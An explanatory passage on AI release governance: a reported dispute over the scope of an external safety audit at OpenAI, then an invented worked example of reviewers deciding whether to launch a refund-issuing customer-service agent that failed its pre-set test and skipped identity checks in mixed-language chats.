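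Evaluators inside a company also need a clear agreement about what they may examine. In November 2026, OpenAI invited Apollo Research and three other organisations to assess its training from within. Six people from Apollo were to spend four months there. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 5, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Either way, a legal requirement for evaluators inside the company would need to specify their access to prevent similar disputes.

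### An invented launch

In this invented example, a company has built an AI agent that serves customers of online shops and can issue refunds. It is Wednesday, and the company has promised to release the agent on Monday. A wrong launch would be 19 times as bad as a needless delay, so the cut-off for launching is a 5% chance that the launch would be wrong. Months ago, the company decided to release the agent only if it issued at most 10 wrong refunds in 1,000 test conversations. In the test just completed, the agent issued 12.

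Seven reviewers write down the chance that the agent isn't ready: 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 30%. The median of 3% supports launching, while the mean of 7% supports waiting. Choosing between the two figures now would be a mistake, because the group doesn't know why one estimate is so high.

An engineer who helped with a small trial gave the 30% estimate. When customers switched between English and Spanish, the agent skipped the identity check in 3 out of 40 conversations. The other reviewers had read only a report on tests in English. After she explains this, everyone estimates again: 10%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 30%. The mean is now 16% and the median 15%, so either figure is a reason to wait.

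The separate scores show the same weakness, as the agent averages four out of five across five questions but scores only two for identity checks. In the premortem, the reviewers imagine that customers have shared the trick online and collected thousands of false refunds over a weekend. A rollback would stop the agent but not recover the money. The group therefore decides to require staff approval for any refund above $50 and to have someone on call at night.

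The product manager argues that 12 mistakes are hardly different from 10. He has a point, since an agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% would make more than 10 mistakes in about 42% of such tests. He suggests running the test again. But an agent with a true rate of 1.2% has about a 35% chance of passing a single test and a 72% chance of passing at least one of three. Repeating the test until the agent passes would make the criterion meaningless.

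The company's technical authority, an engineer with no responsibility for the release date, refuses a waiver. She allows one new test, with fresh conversations, after the team changes the agent. On Thursday the team corrects a rule about refunds and tests the agent on 200 conversations in mixed languages, in which it skips the identity check 14 times. On Friday the agent makes 6 wrong refunds in 1,000 new English conversations, which meets the criterion.

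The team can't fix the language problem by Monday. The reviewers consider a smaller release in which the agent answers only customers who write in English and passes the rest to a human. On average, they put the chance that this version isn't ready at 4%, which is below the cut-off, so it goes out on Monday. Customers who write in other languages wait two more weeks for the agent.

| Step | What it changed | Time |
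|---|---|---|
| First written estimates | Revealed one reviewer's serious doubt | 10 minutes |
| Her explanation and second estimates | Raised the mean from 7% to 16% | 30 minutes |
| Separate scores | Kept a good average from hiding the weak identity check | 45 minutes, mostly before the meeting |
| Premortem | Added a refund limit and a night shift | 30 minutes |
| Test in mixed languages | Confirmed the warning and ruled out a full release | Thursday |
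| Criterion and refused waiver | Forced a correction and a fresh test | Thursday and Friday |

If the engineer had been wrong, the 200 conversations would probably have contained few or no skipped checks, and the company would have spent a day finding that out. The company in the example was also lucky that the correction worked by Friday. If the agent had made 11 wrong refunds in the second test, the company would have had to break either its promise to customers or its own rule.
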